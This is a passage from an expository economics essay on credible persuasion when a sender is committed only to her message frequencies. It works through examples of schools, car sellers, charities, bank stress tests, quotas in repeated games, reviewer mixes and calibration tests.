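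Cyclical monotonicity, as we saw, depends only on which state-action pairs are in use. Call a set of pairs admissible if it passes that test. For a given admissible set *S*, we choose the shares π(θ, *a*) to maximise

Σ π(θ, *a*) *v*(θ, *a*)

subject to three requirements: the shares in each state add up to the prior share μ(θ), every action is obedient, and π(θ, *a*) is 0 for every pair outside *S*. Because the objective and all the requirements are linear in the shares, this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Every outcome that meets the requirements is stable, and every stable outcome meets them for some admissible set. We solve one program for each set, drop any that has no solution, and keep the best result.

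Removing pairs from an admissible set cannot create a profitable rotation, so we need to consider only the maximal sets, which stop being admissible if we add any other pair. If the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular, each maximal set is a staircase that runs from the lowest state and lowest action to the highest state and highest action, raising either the state or the action by one at each step. With *n* states and *m* actions, the number of staircases is the number of ways to choose which *n* − 1 of the *n* + *m* − 2 steps raise the state. Solving one program per staircase means 10 programs for ten states and two actions, and 48,620 for ten states and ten actions.

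The four-action example has four staircases, one for each action that both states may share:

| Shared action | Actions allowed in the low state | Actions allowed in the high state | Sender's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0 |

We can check these by hand. A receiver who is sure of the state takes action 1 or 4, which pays the sender 0 when he is right, so only the shared action can earn her anything. Action 2 pays her 0.75 per case, and he takes it only if the high state is no more likely than the low one. She can therefore get him to take it in all the low-state cases and equally many high-state ones, 80% of the total, for a payoff of 0.6. Action 3 pays her a positive amount in either state, and he will take it in every case, which gives the silent outcome. She gains nothing by sharing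 action 1 or 4, so full revelation is her best choice in those two programs.

A single program would not be enough, because a mixture of two stable outcomes can be unstable. Without the restriction to *S*, the program gives the full-commitment payoff, which is 0.8375 here.

When the payoff is not supermodular, we can use prices from optimal transport to construct the admissible sets. For any list of message prices, the state-message pairs that maximize the sender's payoff minus the message's price in each state form an admissible set. Every admissible set that includes all the states is contained in a set constructed this way.

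### A partial loss

In our next invented example, a charity reports on its projects to a donor, who gives each project 0, 2 or 3 units of money. Half the projects are strong and half are weak. The donor's payoffs from the three amounts are 0, 2 and 3 for a strong project and 0, −1 and −3 for a weak one. The charity's payoff is the donation, plus a tenth of it if the project is strong.

The donor gives 2 if he believes a project is strong with probability at least 1/3, and 3 if the probability is at least 2/3. Both payoffs are strictly supermodular, and the charity always prefers the largest donation, so Proposition 2 guarantees it a gain.

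| | Charity's payoff per project | Donor's payoff per project |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Full revelation | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| Best stable outcome | 2.40 | 0.75 |
| Full commitment | 2.63 | 0.50 |

With full commitment, the charity would send two messages equally often, one leaving the donor with a belief of 1/3 and the other with a belief of 2/3. But it would then want to swap the messages of a strong project that gets 2 and a weak project that gets 3, because that would raise its combined payoff from the two projects by 0.1.

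The three staircases give 1.65, 2.375 and 2.40. The second comes from applying the belief-splitting argument as far as possible. Starting from silence, where every project gets 2, the charity picks out strong projects and gains 1.1 from each. It can pick out half of them, a quarter of all projects, before the donor's belief about the rest falls to 1/3, so it gains 1.1 × 0.25 = 0.275. It does slightly better by recommending 3 for all the strong projects and half the weak ones, and nothing for the others. This policy gains 0.30 over silence, compared with 0.53 under full commitment.

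The donor prefers a charity that is committed only to its message frequencies, because he gets 0.75 instead of 0.50. The receiver in the four-action example prefers a fully committed sender, whose best policy gives him 0.75, compared with 0.72 when the sender is silent.

The size of the charity's bonus for strong projects matters too. Suppose the bonus is some other fraction of the donation:

| Bonus for strong projects | Full commitment | Best stable payoff | Silence |
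|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 2.37 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2.10 |
| 50% | 3.17 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 200% | 5.25 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

As the earlier results imply, a charity with no bonus loses nothing by lacking commitment, and one with a negative bonus cannot persuade the donor at all. A charity with a small positive bonus β loses 1/4 − β/6 compared with full commitment. This loss shrinks as the bonus grows and reaches zero at a bonus of 150%, because at that level and above, the charity's best full-commitment policy is comonotone.

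### Two moderate beliefs

In both examples, the sender would like to induce two different beliefs, each of which leaves the receiver unsure of the state. With two states and a strictly supermodular sender, the credibility requirement lowers her payoff exactly when this is so. Her best full-commitment policy splits the prior into the two beliefs at the ends of a straight segment of the concave envelope. If one of those beliefs leaves the receiver certain of the state, or if revealing nothing is already best, the policy is comonotone and she loses nothing. The charity therefore loses only if the share of strong projects lies strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

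Research on monotone persuasion extends this to many states. Kolotilin and colleagues study a sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's expected value of the state given the message. Under a monotone policy, the sender divides the range of states into intervals and single points, and reports only which of these contains the true state. In their model, law or practice restricts the sender to such policies. For example, a bank regulator may be unable to give weaker banks higher scores. But if a sender's payoff is strictly supermodular, her own incentives limit her in nearly the same way.

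How much the sender loses depends on the shape of her payoff. Suppose it is convex for low estimates and concave for high ones. Convexity favours separating states and concavity favours pooling them, so her best policy reveals the low states and pools the high ones under a single message. With finitely many states, the policy may have to randomise between revealing and pooling the cutoff state. Kolotilin and colleagues do not let a monotone policy randomise, so their sender can lose a little. But a comonotone outcome may split one state between two neighbouring actions, so this policy would pass Lin and Liu's test.

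The sender can lose more if her payoff is concave, then convex, then concave again. She may then want to produce only two moderate estimates. Suppose the state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and she wants an estimate of 0.4 in half the cases and 0.6 in the other half (our numbers). If she cuts the range at 0.8, the lower part averages 0.4 as she wants, but the upper part averages 0.9. Moving the cut doesn't help, because the two averages always differ by 0.5.

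She can hit both targets with a non-monotone policy that sends one message for states between 0.15 and 0.65 and another for all the rest. The second message pools the worst states with the best ones. As we saw, even a slight preference for higher estimates in higher states would make such a policy unstable. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that in situations like this the best monotone policy either uses a single cutoff or reveals nothing.

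They apply this to a government that decides which media outlets to permit. Each outlet endorses the government if the government's quality exceeds the outlet's threshold, and each citizen supports the government if her estimate of its quality exceeds her own threshold. In a polarised society, where citizens' thresholds cluster around two values, the government either censors every outlet or permits one moderate outlet.

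When the receiver chooses from a continuum of actions, supermodular payoffs alone don't ensure that the sender's best policy is monotone. Mensch gives an additional single-crossing condition on the sender's payoff that does ensure it. He also shows how to compute the best monotone policy when the sender has to use one. A strictly supermodular sender who is bound only to her message frequencies faces that kind of constraint, so his method could replace our linear programs when there are too many staircases to check.

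### Stress tests and bank runs

With two actions, partial losses can still arise if the sender's incentives agree with the receiver's in some states and oppose them in others. The stress test in Lin and Liu's 2021 draft does not rule out such cases.

A regulator publishes a test result for each bank, and two large investors then decide whether to lend to it or withdraw. If both lend, the bank survives and each investor gets 1. An investor who withdraws gets 0. One who lends alone gets *r*(θ), which rises with the bank's health θ and is negative for the weakest banks. Unless both lend, the bank defaults with probability φ(θ), which falls with its health. A crisis costs society *L*, and each loan earns a return η(θ), which rises with the bank's health. The regulator wants high returns and few crises, so if both investors lend instead of withdrawing she gains

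*G*(θ) = 2η(θ) + φ(θ)*L*.

If *r*(θ) is positive on average given the test result, each investor lends regardless of what the other does. Otherwise both may withdraw because each expects the other to, and the regulator plans for that outcome. To get them to lend, she must therefore make lending worthwhile on average even for an investor who lends alone. This lets Lin and Liu treat the two investors as a single receiver who gets *r*(θ) from lending and 0 from withdrawing.

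Their result has two thresholds for *L*. Below the lower one, returns dominate *G*, which then rises with the bank's health, and the regulator's best full-commitment test is credible. Above the upper one, the risk of default dominates, so *G* falls with the bank's health and the test loses its credibility. The result doesn't cover values between the thresholds, so we work out an example with three equally common kinds of bank:

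| | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on both loans, 2η | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Default risk unless both lend, φ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Payoff from lending alone, *r* | −4 | 1 | 2 |

Since *r* averages −1/3, the investors withdraw from every bank if they get no information. With full commitment, the regulator would pass all the strong and middling banks and just under three quarters of the weak ones. The last two columns show how much she gains per bank, compared with runs on all of them. (She can come as close as she likes to these figures.)

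| Crisis cost *L* | *G* for weak, middling and strong banks | Full commitment | Best stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2, 2.4, 8.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 6, 4, 9 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 18, 8, 11 | 10.8 | 0 |

At a crisis cost of 10, the regulator gains most from saving strong banks, then weak ones, then middling ones. Under the two-action test, she can't credibly pass any middling bank unless she also passes every weak one, and investors would not lend to the banks that passed if every weak bank were among them. Her best stable policy passes the strong banks and just under half of the weak ones, and fails every middling bank, although investors would lend to a bank they knew was middling.

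Once the crisis cost exceeds 16, she gains more from saving a weak bank than a strong one, and her test no longer prevents any runs. The investors lose too, since each now earns nothing but would have earned 1 from almost 92% of the banks under her full-commitment test.

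## What would hold a sender to her message frequencies?

So far we have assumed that a school that promises to pass 600 of its 1,000 students does pass 600, and have asked only which students it passes. But if the employer hired everyone with a pass, the school would rather pass all 1,000, so something has to hold it to its promise.

### A receiver who stops believing

Lin and Liu offer one answer in a one-shot game. The sender chooses any reporting policy, and a state and a message are then drawn at random from it. The receiver sees the message and the policy's message distribution before he acts. The sender can choose a distribution he did not expect, but he can then respond differently.

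Suppose the employer expects 600 passes and hires the students who passed if he sees that number. If he sees any other number, he decides that the grades mean nothing, relies on his prior of 0.3 and hires nobody. A school that passed 700 students would place none of them, and its payoff would drop from 0.9 to 0. It could still pass a different 600 students, but it would gain nothing because its policy is credible.

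Lin and Liu prove (Proposition 6) that this works in general. An outcome can arise in an equilibrium of the game if the policy is credible, the receiver responds optimally, and the sender gets at least her worst no-information payoff. These conditions are also necessary when neither party randomises over strategies. The payoff condition is needed because the sender can always guarantee herself that payoff by sending the same message in every case. The receiver then knows that the message is uninformative, so he must choose an action that is best given the prior. In the earlier example with four actions, full revelation is stable but earns the sender 0. She would get 0.8 by always sending the same message, so full revelation is not an equilibrium of this game.

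The result depends on what the receiver believes when he sees an unexpected distribution. If the employer ignores the grades, the school has no reason to assign them with care, so his disbelief is at least consistent. But another belief seems just as reasonable to me. The employer knows that the school prefers to place strong students, so when he sees 500 passes he could infer that all 300 strong students are among them, and hire all 500.

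The two beliefs lead to different predictions. If the employer distrusts every surprise, the school can get stuck in an equilibrium where it passes 100 strong students and nobody else, for a payoff of 0.2, because he would not believe a higher pass rate. If he reasons from the school's preferences, he will hire everyone who passes if no more than 600 do, so the school will pass 600. Under either belief, he would refuse to hire if 700 students passed, because at most 300 of them could be strong.

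If the sender doesn't care which states get which messages, the receiver can't use her preferences to interpret an unexpected message distribution. For example, a seller who values all unsold cars equally might assign an unexpected number of passes to her cars in any way.

### Counting a finite number of reports

In this game the receiver sees the policy's exact message distribution. In practice he counts reports, and the count varies by chance even if the sender keeps her promise. If each of *N* cars passes independently with probability 0.6, the pass rate has a standard error, or typical distance from 60%, of √(0.24/*N*). The mix of cars varies too. The last column of the table is for a seller who wants to pass exactly the good cars but has to pass exactly 30% of the lot.

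| Cars | Standard error of a 60% pass rate | Standard deviation of the number of good cars | Cars she has to mislabel, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 45.8 | 36.6 |

Noise in the pass rate lets a school pass somewhat more students than it promised without being detected. An employer who sees 100 grades and allows for two standard errors would accept up to 69 passes where the school had promised 60, so the school would pass 69 every time. On average, only 30 of those 69 students would be strong, and the employer would do better not to hire. To keep the actual number of passes at 60, he needs the school to promise about 50. With 10,000 grades, a promise of 59% is enough. He can also pool several years of grades, because ten classes with 69 passes each make 690 in 1,000, almost six standard errors above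 60%.

A quota removes this room by requiring an exact number of passes, but it also causes errors. If the seller must pass exactly 30 cars, five good cars fail when the lot contains 35 good ones, and five bad cars pass when it contains only 25. So wrong labels alone don't prove that she is dishonest.

Lin and Liu check whether noise of this kind undermines their theory. In their finite model, *N* cases are drawn at random from the prior, and the sender has a quota for each message. She sees all the cases and labels them however suits her best within those quotas. The receiver's response to each message must be optimal on average over the possible samples.

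Their Proposition 5 links this model to the infinite population in both directions. In one direction, if we can find credible finite policies, with optimal responses, as close as we like to a policy in the infinite model, then that policy is also credible and the responses to it are optimal. "Close" means that the quotas are near the promised message distribution, the receiver responds in the same way, and the shares of each state and message are very probably near those of the infinite model.

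Whatever quotas the car seller has, she still sells the bad cars first, so the buyer refuses to buy, however few or many cars are on the lot.

In the other direction, Lin and Liu show that finite policies approximate a policy in the infinite model if incentives are strict, meaning that any undetectable deviation would make the sender strictly worse off and any other response would make the receiver strictly worse off. Without strict incentives, the approximation can fail. Suppose an employer gains nothing from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. With an infinite population and honest grades, he is willing to hire the students who pass. But in a finite class, however large, any quota of passes leaves some chance that there will be too few strong students to fill it. A weak student then passes, so the employer would lose on average by hiring those who pass, and he hires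 nobody.

Strict incentives are not always necessary. Our school's best policy leaves the employer exactly indifferent, but with a quota of 60 passes in 100 he would refuse. Very rarely, a class has more than 60 strong students and some of them must fail, which pulls the average share of strong students among the passes slightly below half. If the school sets the quota at 59, almost 51% of the students who pass are strong, and its payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.89.

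Strictness on the sender's side means that only one policy is best for her. The proof uses this to show that her best labelling of a sample with nearly the expected mix must be close to that policy. If two very different labellings are equally good for her, she may still choose the right one, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### Quotas that keep people honest

Economists used quotas to make people report honestly before applying them to persuasion. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein considered a group that faces the same kind of decision many times. Each member must report each of his possible preferences as often as it is known to occur. With enough decisions, the group can come as close as it likes to an efficient outcome.

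If members of a household planning ten outings can call any outing very important, they will say so about all ten. If each of them may say it about only three, they will pick the three they care about most. Each member's payoff is supermodular, because extra weight is worth more to her on an outing that matters more. That is why a quota works on her, as it does on the school but not on the car seller.

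Some kinds of message limit how often the sender can use them. Lin and Liu mention work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) on a sender who ranks several issues. She can rank them falsely, but she can't put two of them first, so nobody has to check how often she uses each rank.

As we saw earlier, Rahman connected quotas with payments. Jérôme Renault, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille brought quotas into repeated communication in *Dynamic Sender–Receiver Games* (2013), where both parties see past messages and actions but only the sender sees the states. Their central condition for an equilibrium is that honest reporting is at least as good for the sender as any other way of reporting that reproduces the true frequencies of the states. Lin and Liu's sender has more freedom because she can send the same message in different states and chooses the message frequencies herself.

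Universities have imposed quotas on themselves. From 2004 to 2014, Princeton asked each department to keep A-range grades below 35% of the grades in its undergraduate courses. Applying the limit to departments instead of single courses makes sense because the share of students who do A-range work varies more by chance in a small class. If each student has a 35% chance of doing A-range work, the number who do so in a seminar of ten has a standard deviation of 1.5 around an average of 3.5. Among 1,000 grades, the standard deviation is 15 around an average of 350. The limit sets only a maximum, but that is enough to constrain a sender who always wants to give more top grades.

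### A receiver who keeps the count himself

Jain shows how a receiver could enforce quotas without any outside authority. In each period of a repeated game, the sender sees a new state and sends a message, and the receiver acts. The sender never learns what the receiver did or what she herself earned, so she can't reward or punish him. He can check only her messages, because he never learns the states.

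The receiver divides time into blocks of equal length and gives each message a quota for the block. While a message is within its quota, he responds to it as he would under the one-shot policy. Once the quota is used up, he treats each further copy of that message as a different message whose quota still has room. He can pick the replacement at random, with probability proportional to its remaining quota. By the end of the block, he has used each response exactly as often as planned, whatever the sender sent.

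In a block of 1,000 students, the quotas might be 600 passes and 400 fails. Once the school has passed 600 students, the employer turns down everyone else in the block, and once it has failed 400, he hires everyone else, including those who fail. When the school keeps to its policy, he overrides about 12 grades per block, all near the end. In blocks of 10,000, he overrides about 39, or 0.4%.

The next table shows what the sender gains per case by departing from her policy. We ignore the few overrides that happen when she sends 60% passes.

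| What the sender does | School | Car seller |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to her policy | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Passes every case | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| Passes only weak students or bad cars, in 60% of all cases | 0.60 | 1.50 |

A school that passes everyone still places only the first 600 students in the block, and on average only 180 of them are strong. More generally, the receiver's rule turns any change in the sender's behaviour into an undetectable deviation from the one-shot policy. If that policy is credible, she can't gain from any such change. The car seller's policy isn't credible, so the quota doesn't hold her to it.

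Jain's main theorem is that the parties can sustain every equilibrium payoff of the one-shot model with fixed message frequencies, and every average of such payoffs. To get an average, they split each block into parts with separate quotas, which can achieve more than a single policy with one set of quotas can. The charity in our earlier example could alternate between its best stable policy and silence. Under a single quota, it would again want to swap strong projects that get 2 with weak ones that get 3. With separate quotas, these projects fall in different parts of the block, so the charity can't trade one message for the other.

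If the states are independent from one period to the next, Jain proves that the parties can't sustain anything else. In the car example, the seller promises to pass every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones, but she could instead fail every good car and pass 6/7 of the bad ones. Under both policies, each car passes with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The buyer therefore can't tell the two policies apart by counting pairs of passes, looking for long runs or applying any other test to the sequence of messages. This makes the one-shot model exact, up to averaging across message distributions.

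### Cases that resemble their neighbours

When states are correlated, the receiver can test more than the overall message frequencies. Suppose half the cars are good, and each car has the same quality as the one before it with probability 2/3. Honest labels then match the previous label two thirds of the time. If the seller mislabels one car in five at random, she still passes half the cars, but only 56% of her labels match the previous one. That difference would be easy to detect over 1,000 cars.

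A careful seller can avoid this. We can think of quality here as staying the same with probability 1/3 and otherwise being a fresh draw. At each fresh draw, she decides whether to mislabel, and she sticks to that decision until the next one. She knows there was a fresh draw if the quality has changed, and otherwise she tosses a coin to decide whether to act as if there was one. Her labels then follow exactly the same pattern as honest ones.

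Renault, Solan and Vieille showed that the sender can do this whenever the chance of moving to a new state does not depend on the previous state. Jain's main theorem makes the same assumption about states that change over time. The sender bases each message on her previous message and the current state, so that each message always leaves the receiver with the same belief as in the one-shot model.

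In such cases, tests on pairs can help, but only if some messages do not report the current state. In one of Jain's examples, two states are equally common and each carries over to the next period with probability 2/3. The sender reveals the state in every odd period and repeats the same message in the following even period, even if the state has changed. The receiver is therefore certain of the state in odd periods and two-thirds sure of it in even ones. If an even-period message ever differs from the one before, he ignores all later messages and takes an action that gives the sender a payoff of 0.

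| Sender's average payoff | Odd periods | Even periods | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan | 0.50 | 2.67 | 1.58 |
| Swaps the two messages | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.42 |

She would like to swap the messages in odd periods only. That would leave the frequencies unchanged, but the receiver would notice the broken pairs. To keep the pairs intact, she would have to swap the even-period messages too, and she would lose more there than she would gain in odd periods. The receiver earns 7/3 per period on average. Jain shows that with fixed frequencies alone he could get at most 2, even by averaging across message distributions.

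### Does repetition replace commitment?

*Goodwill in communication* (Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2022) seems to contradict Jain's conclusion. It too studies an expert who advises a decision-maker over time, where the decision-maker can't observe the quality of the advice and the expert can't observe the response to it. It finds that an ongoing relationship often helps the expert but can never restore commitment.

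The prosecutor's payoff doesn't depend on the state, so Jain's quotas give her as much as full commitment would. In contrast, Jain says that the analysis by Kuvalekar and colleagues implies that repetition gives such a sender no more than one-shot cheap talk, which for the prosecutor means no convictions.

The two analyses differ in how strictly the receiver must optimize. Kuvalekar and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party's choice must be optimal after every possible history, given that party's beliefs. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which requires only that neither party can gain more than a small amount by deviating. That amount can be as small as we like if the parties are patient enough.

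If the judge always has to respond optimally, the prosecutor's equilibrium payoff must be 0. His beliefs after her possible messages average 0.3, so in every case she sends, with positive probability, some message that leads him to acquit. Since she doesn't care who is guilty, and cases are independent, that message must be as good for her as any other. She could therefore send such a message in every case and do as well as she does in equilibrium. But then he would never convict, so she would get 0. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, uses a similar argument for receivers who can see past states.

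The argument fails with Jain's quotas. If the prosecutor recommended acquittal in every case, the judge would acquit the first 400 defendants in each block of 1,000 and convict the other 600, even though she had recommended acquitting them too. A judge who responds optimally to his beliefs would not do that.

The school can gain something even if the employer always responds optimally. Suppose it passes only strong students, but after each pass it gives the next four students random grades, which the employer ignores. This equilibrium is our own construction, and it requires a patient school. On average, the school places one strong student for every 7.3 students it grades, for a payoff of 0.27 per student. With each pass, it forgoes the future payoff from four students, or about 1.09. That is more than the 1 it would gain by placing a weak student but less than the 2 it gets for a strong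 one, so it has no reason to lie.

Economists call this money burning, because the sender destroys some of her own payoff to make a message believable. Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that their repeated game is equivalent to one-shot cheap talk in which the expert can burn money up to some limit. Burning money does not raise a cheap-talk sender's payoff if her preferences don't depend on the state, as *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (2024) also finds. The prosecutor would have to burn the whole value of a conviction before she was willing to recommend an acquittal.

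For the school, we can put a limit on the gain. It will fail a weak student only if passing him would cost it at least 1 in the future. A strong student's pass costs the same, so it is worth at most 2 − 1 = 1. Three students in ten are strong, which gives the school at most 0.3 per student. A similar calculation gives the car seller at most 0.3 per car. With independent cases, the sender's best payoffs are:

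| | One-shot cheap talk | Repetition, receiver always responds optimally | Repetition with Jain's quotas | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| School | 0 | at most 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Car seller | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Jain's quotas thus require commitment from the receiver instead of the sender, because he has to follow a rule he would sometimes rather break. He loses little by following it when blocks are long. Suppose the school passes half its students, including all the strong ones, so that the employer gains 0.1 per student by following its grades. Overriding grades to meet the quotas lowers his payoff by 0.024 per student in blocks of 100, 0.008 in blocks of 1,000 and 0.002 in blocks of 10,000. But the loss never reaches zero, and because the school can't see whom he hires, he loses nothing later by making an exception.

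I find Jain's version more convincing when something other than willpower limits the receiver. An employer with 600 vacancies for every 1,000 students can't hire a 601st, however good the grade. This limit is enough to restrain the school. The school will use all 600 passes anyway, so the employer never has to commit to hiring students who failed. But if each student applies to a different employer, no employer has a reason to reject a good applicant just because the school has already passed 600 others.

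## What changes if the receiver sees more or less than the frequencies?

Suppose the buyer on the lot of 1,000 cars later finds out how many of the 600 cars he bought were good. The seller promised 300. If he counts 300, he knows that every good car passed, that the other 300 passes went to bad cars, and that only bad cars failed. The seller can no longer swap labels without changing his count. Her best full-commitment policy is then credible, and she earns 1.2 per car instead of 0.3.

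### How much the frequencies hide

A policy for *n* states and *k* messages is a table with *n* rows and *k* columns. The receiver knows the row totals from the prior and the column totals from the tally of messages. If he also knew every entry outside one row and one column, he could find the rest by subtraction. The frequencies therefore leave (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) numbers undetermined. That is one number with two states and two messages, four with three of each, and 81 with ten of each. This count and the two examples that follow are ours, not Lin and Liu's.

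With two states and two messages, any further statistic reveals the whole policy if it would change when a good car and a bad car swap labels. Examples are the share of passed cars that are good and the share of good cars that pass. The fail rate doesn't help, because it follows from the pass rate.

With more states and messages, the receiver may need only enough of the hidden numbers to rule out the deviations that would benefit the sender. The training college, for example, could not gain by swapping the reports of two graduates, but it could gain by rotating the reports of all three types. Suppose the employer also checks that everyone the college recommends for job 1 is of type 1. The college can then only swap the reports of types 2 and 3, which lowers its payoff from each such pair from 2 to 1.5. Truthful reporting is now credible, although the employer still does not see one of the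 four numbers.

In principle, the receiver can always rule out a profitable deviation by checking one number, the sender's average payoff, because a deviation that leaves it unchanged gains the sender nothing. On the car lot, the buyer could check the value of the seller's unsold stock. She promised to keep only worthless cars, but after the secret switch her stock is worth 300. In practice, a sender's payoff is seldom public.

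### When the receiver sees only an average

A receiver may also see less than the frequencies. Suppose a school gives grades of 1, 2 and 3, and the employer sees each student's grade but only the average grade for the school. Because of how he responds, the three grades are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the school, whatever the student's ability. (This example is ours too.)

If the school gives each grade to a third of its students, the average grade is 2 and its payoff is (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.33 per student. If it gives half of them a 1 and the other half a 3, the average is still 2 but its payoff rises to 1.5. Because the school's payoff is state-independent, every policy would be credible if the employer saw the frequencies, but seeing only the average doesn't guarantee this.

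When the receiver sees the frequencies, each message can have its own price, but when he sees only the average grade, the price of a grade must rise by the same amount β with each point. The school is willing to give a 2 instead of a 1 only if β is at most 1, and a 2 instead of a 3 only if β is at least 2. No β meets both conditions, so no policy that uses the middle grade is credible.

If the three grades were worth 0, 2 and 3, the school would instead want to replace a 1 and a 3 with two 2s. The average works as well as the frequencies for every policy only when the grades' values are evenly spaced, such as 0, 1.5 and 3.

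### Who writes the reviews

The receiver in *Persuasion Through Reviewers* (Zhang 2026) has a different kind of incomplete statistic. The sender speaks through reviewers. She chooses their population, and the receiver meets one at random. Each reviewer follows a fixed rule that assigns a message to each state. If a product is either good or bad and a review is either praise or criticism, there are four possible rules. Honest reviewers praise good products and criticise bad ones, contrarians do the reverse, enthusiasts praise everything, and grumblers criticise everything.

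If all four types are available, the sender can reproduce any reporting policy by mixing them. But the receiver sees only the total share of reviewers in certain groups. For example, a "verified purchase" label excludes some fake reviews but doesn't separate honest customers from enthusiasts.

A seller for whom an unsold car is worth nothing can implement her best policy with 4/7 honest reviewers and 3/7 enthusiasts, who together praise every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones. Suppose that there are no contrarians and that buyers can't tell honest reviewers from enthusiasts. As long as buyers buy the cars that get praise, an honest reviewer earns the seller an average of 0.6 per car, because only 30% of the cars are good, while an enthusiast earns her 2. She therefore replaces all the honest reviewers with enthusiasts. Every car then gets praise, so buyers learn nothing from it and don't buy.

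Suppose buyers can count the honest reviewers but can't tell enthusiasts from grumblers. She fills the other 3/7 of the places with enthusiasts, as buyers expect, and earns 1.2. Unlike the first label, the one covering enthusiasts and grumblers doesn't hide a substitution that would hurt buyers.

Zhang's condition makes this precise. Let *r*(θ) be the message that a reviewer of type *r* sends in state θ, and *w*(*a*) the sender's value from action *a*. The type's worth to her is

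*W*(*r*) = Σ μ(θ) *w*(σ(*r*(θ))),

where the sum runs over the states. Zhang calls a policy admissible if the sender can build it from reviewers who each have the highest worth in their own group, when σ is the receiver's best response to that same policy. If he sees the exact mix of types, each group contains only one type, so every policy is admissible and she has full commitment. If he sees nothing about the mix, she picks the types with the highest worth overall. Her reports are then as uninformative as in the car seller's cheap talk, unless two messages tie for the highest value.

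The sender's payoff in this model does not depend on the state, so she gains nothing by relabelling cases without changing the message frequencies. But replacing an honest reviewer with an enthusiast makes praise more common. Zhang notes that the problem would disappear if the receiver could see how often each message is sent.

The loss from a coarse label can be small or large. In Zhang's examples, a product is good with probability 0.4, and the receiver can't tell enthusiasts from grumblers. Under the full-commitment policy, he believes the product is good with probability 0.7 after praise and 0.2 after criticism. The sender gets 2 from praise and 1 from criticism, for an average of 1.4. This policy criticises 30% of good products and 80% of bad ones, which requires at least 10% of the reviewers to be grumblers. But the sender gets more from praise, so she would secretly replace the grumblers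 with enthusiasts.

If her payoff changes gradually with the receiver's belief, she can adopt a policy without grumblers, in which praise raises his belief only to 0.64. Her payoff falls only to about 1.32. In the other example, her payoff moves in steps. Some confidence in the product makes it profitable, more confidence attracts competitors who wipe out the profit, and only a belief of at least 0.7 restores it, so a belief of 0.64 is worth nothing to her. Her best remaining option is a policy under which criticism is the more valuable message, which gives her about 0.75.

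A platform can avoid these losses by identifying only some of the types. With three states and three messages, there are 27 types. Zhang proves that the sender can achieve any full-commitment outcome if the receiver can identify a suitable 19 of them, provided she is free to choose which message counts as good news. The model assumes that reviewers never change their rules, which seems reasonable to me for habitual enthusiasts but less so for reviewers who accept payment.

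### Comparing claims with outcomes

The property website Redfin calls a listing a "hot home" if its algorithm gives the house at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Redfin keeps the algorithm secret, but anyone can compare the claim with later sales. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) reports that only 53.1% of 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, had an accepted offer within two weeks.

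A forecast is calibrated if the probability it states matches the share of cases in which the event happens. A calibration test therefore checks how often each state occurs when the sender uses a given message, whereas a tally shows only how often the sender uses that message. With both, the receiver can work out the whole policy, because multiplying the number of passes by the share of passed cars that are good gives the number of good cars that passed.

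In Guo and Shmaya's model, the sender faces a penalty proportional to the gap between what her messages claim and what is true, averaged over her messages. The penalty could represent damage to her reputation. Guo and Shmaya prove that, for almost all payoffs, a high enough penalty lets the sender get as close as she likes to her full-commitment payoff. This holds even if her payoff depends on the state, so a calibration test can help the original car seller, who gains nothing from a check on frequencies.

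Checking the frequencies makes a weak calibration test much more effective, as the car lot shows. Suppose a pass is supposed to mean a 50% chance that the car is good, and a fail a 0% chance. Each extra bad car that the seller passes earns her 2 and adds half a unit to the total gap, so the cost must be at least 4 per unit to deter her. If the buyer also checks the pass rate, the seller can only pass a bad car in place of a good one. That earns her 1 and adds two units to the gap, one for each message, so a cost of 0.5 per unit is enough.

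When the cost is too low for full commitment, the sender and the receiver both adapt. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, the sender gets 1 for every sale. The buyer would gain 1 from three eighths of the products, lose 1 from half of them and lose 2 from the remaining eighth. With a cost of 1 per unit, the sender could use her full-commitment messages or choose messages that differ more from each other:

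| | Products recommended | Chance of a sale after a recommendation | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-commitment messages | 75% | 50% | 0.375 |
| More distant messages | 62.5% | 80% | 0.5 |

The buyer has to turn down some recommendations, because otherwise the sender would make too many. With the more distant messages, she recommends all the good products, all the worst ones and a quarter of the middling ones. Because she recommends the worst products too, she leaves out only middling ones. She claims that only a fifth of the recommended products are middling, so each extra middling product she recommends widens the gap by 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the full-commitment messages. The buyer can therefore trust her more, and he buys more often.

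In Jain and Perchet (2024), *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, the receiver runs the test himself on past forecasts and outcomes. He follows the sender's forecasts as long as she passes, and she incurs a penalty in every period she fails. In their example, each day's weather is the same as the previous day's with probability 0.8. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one.

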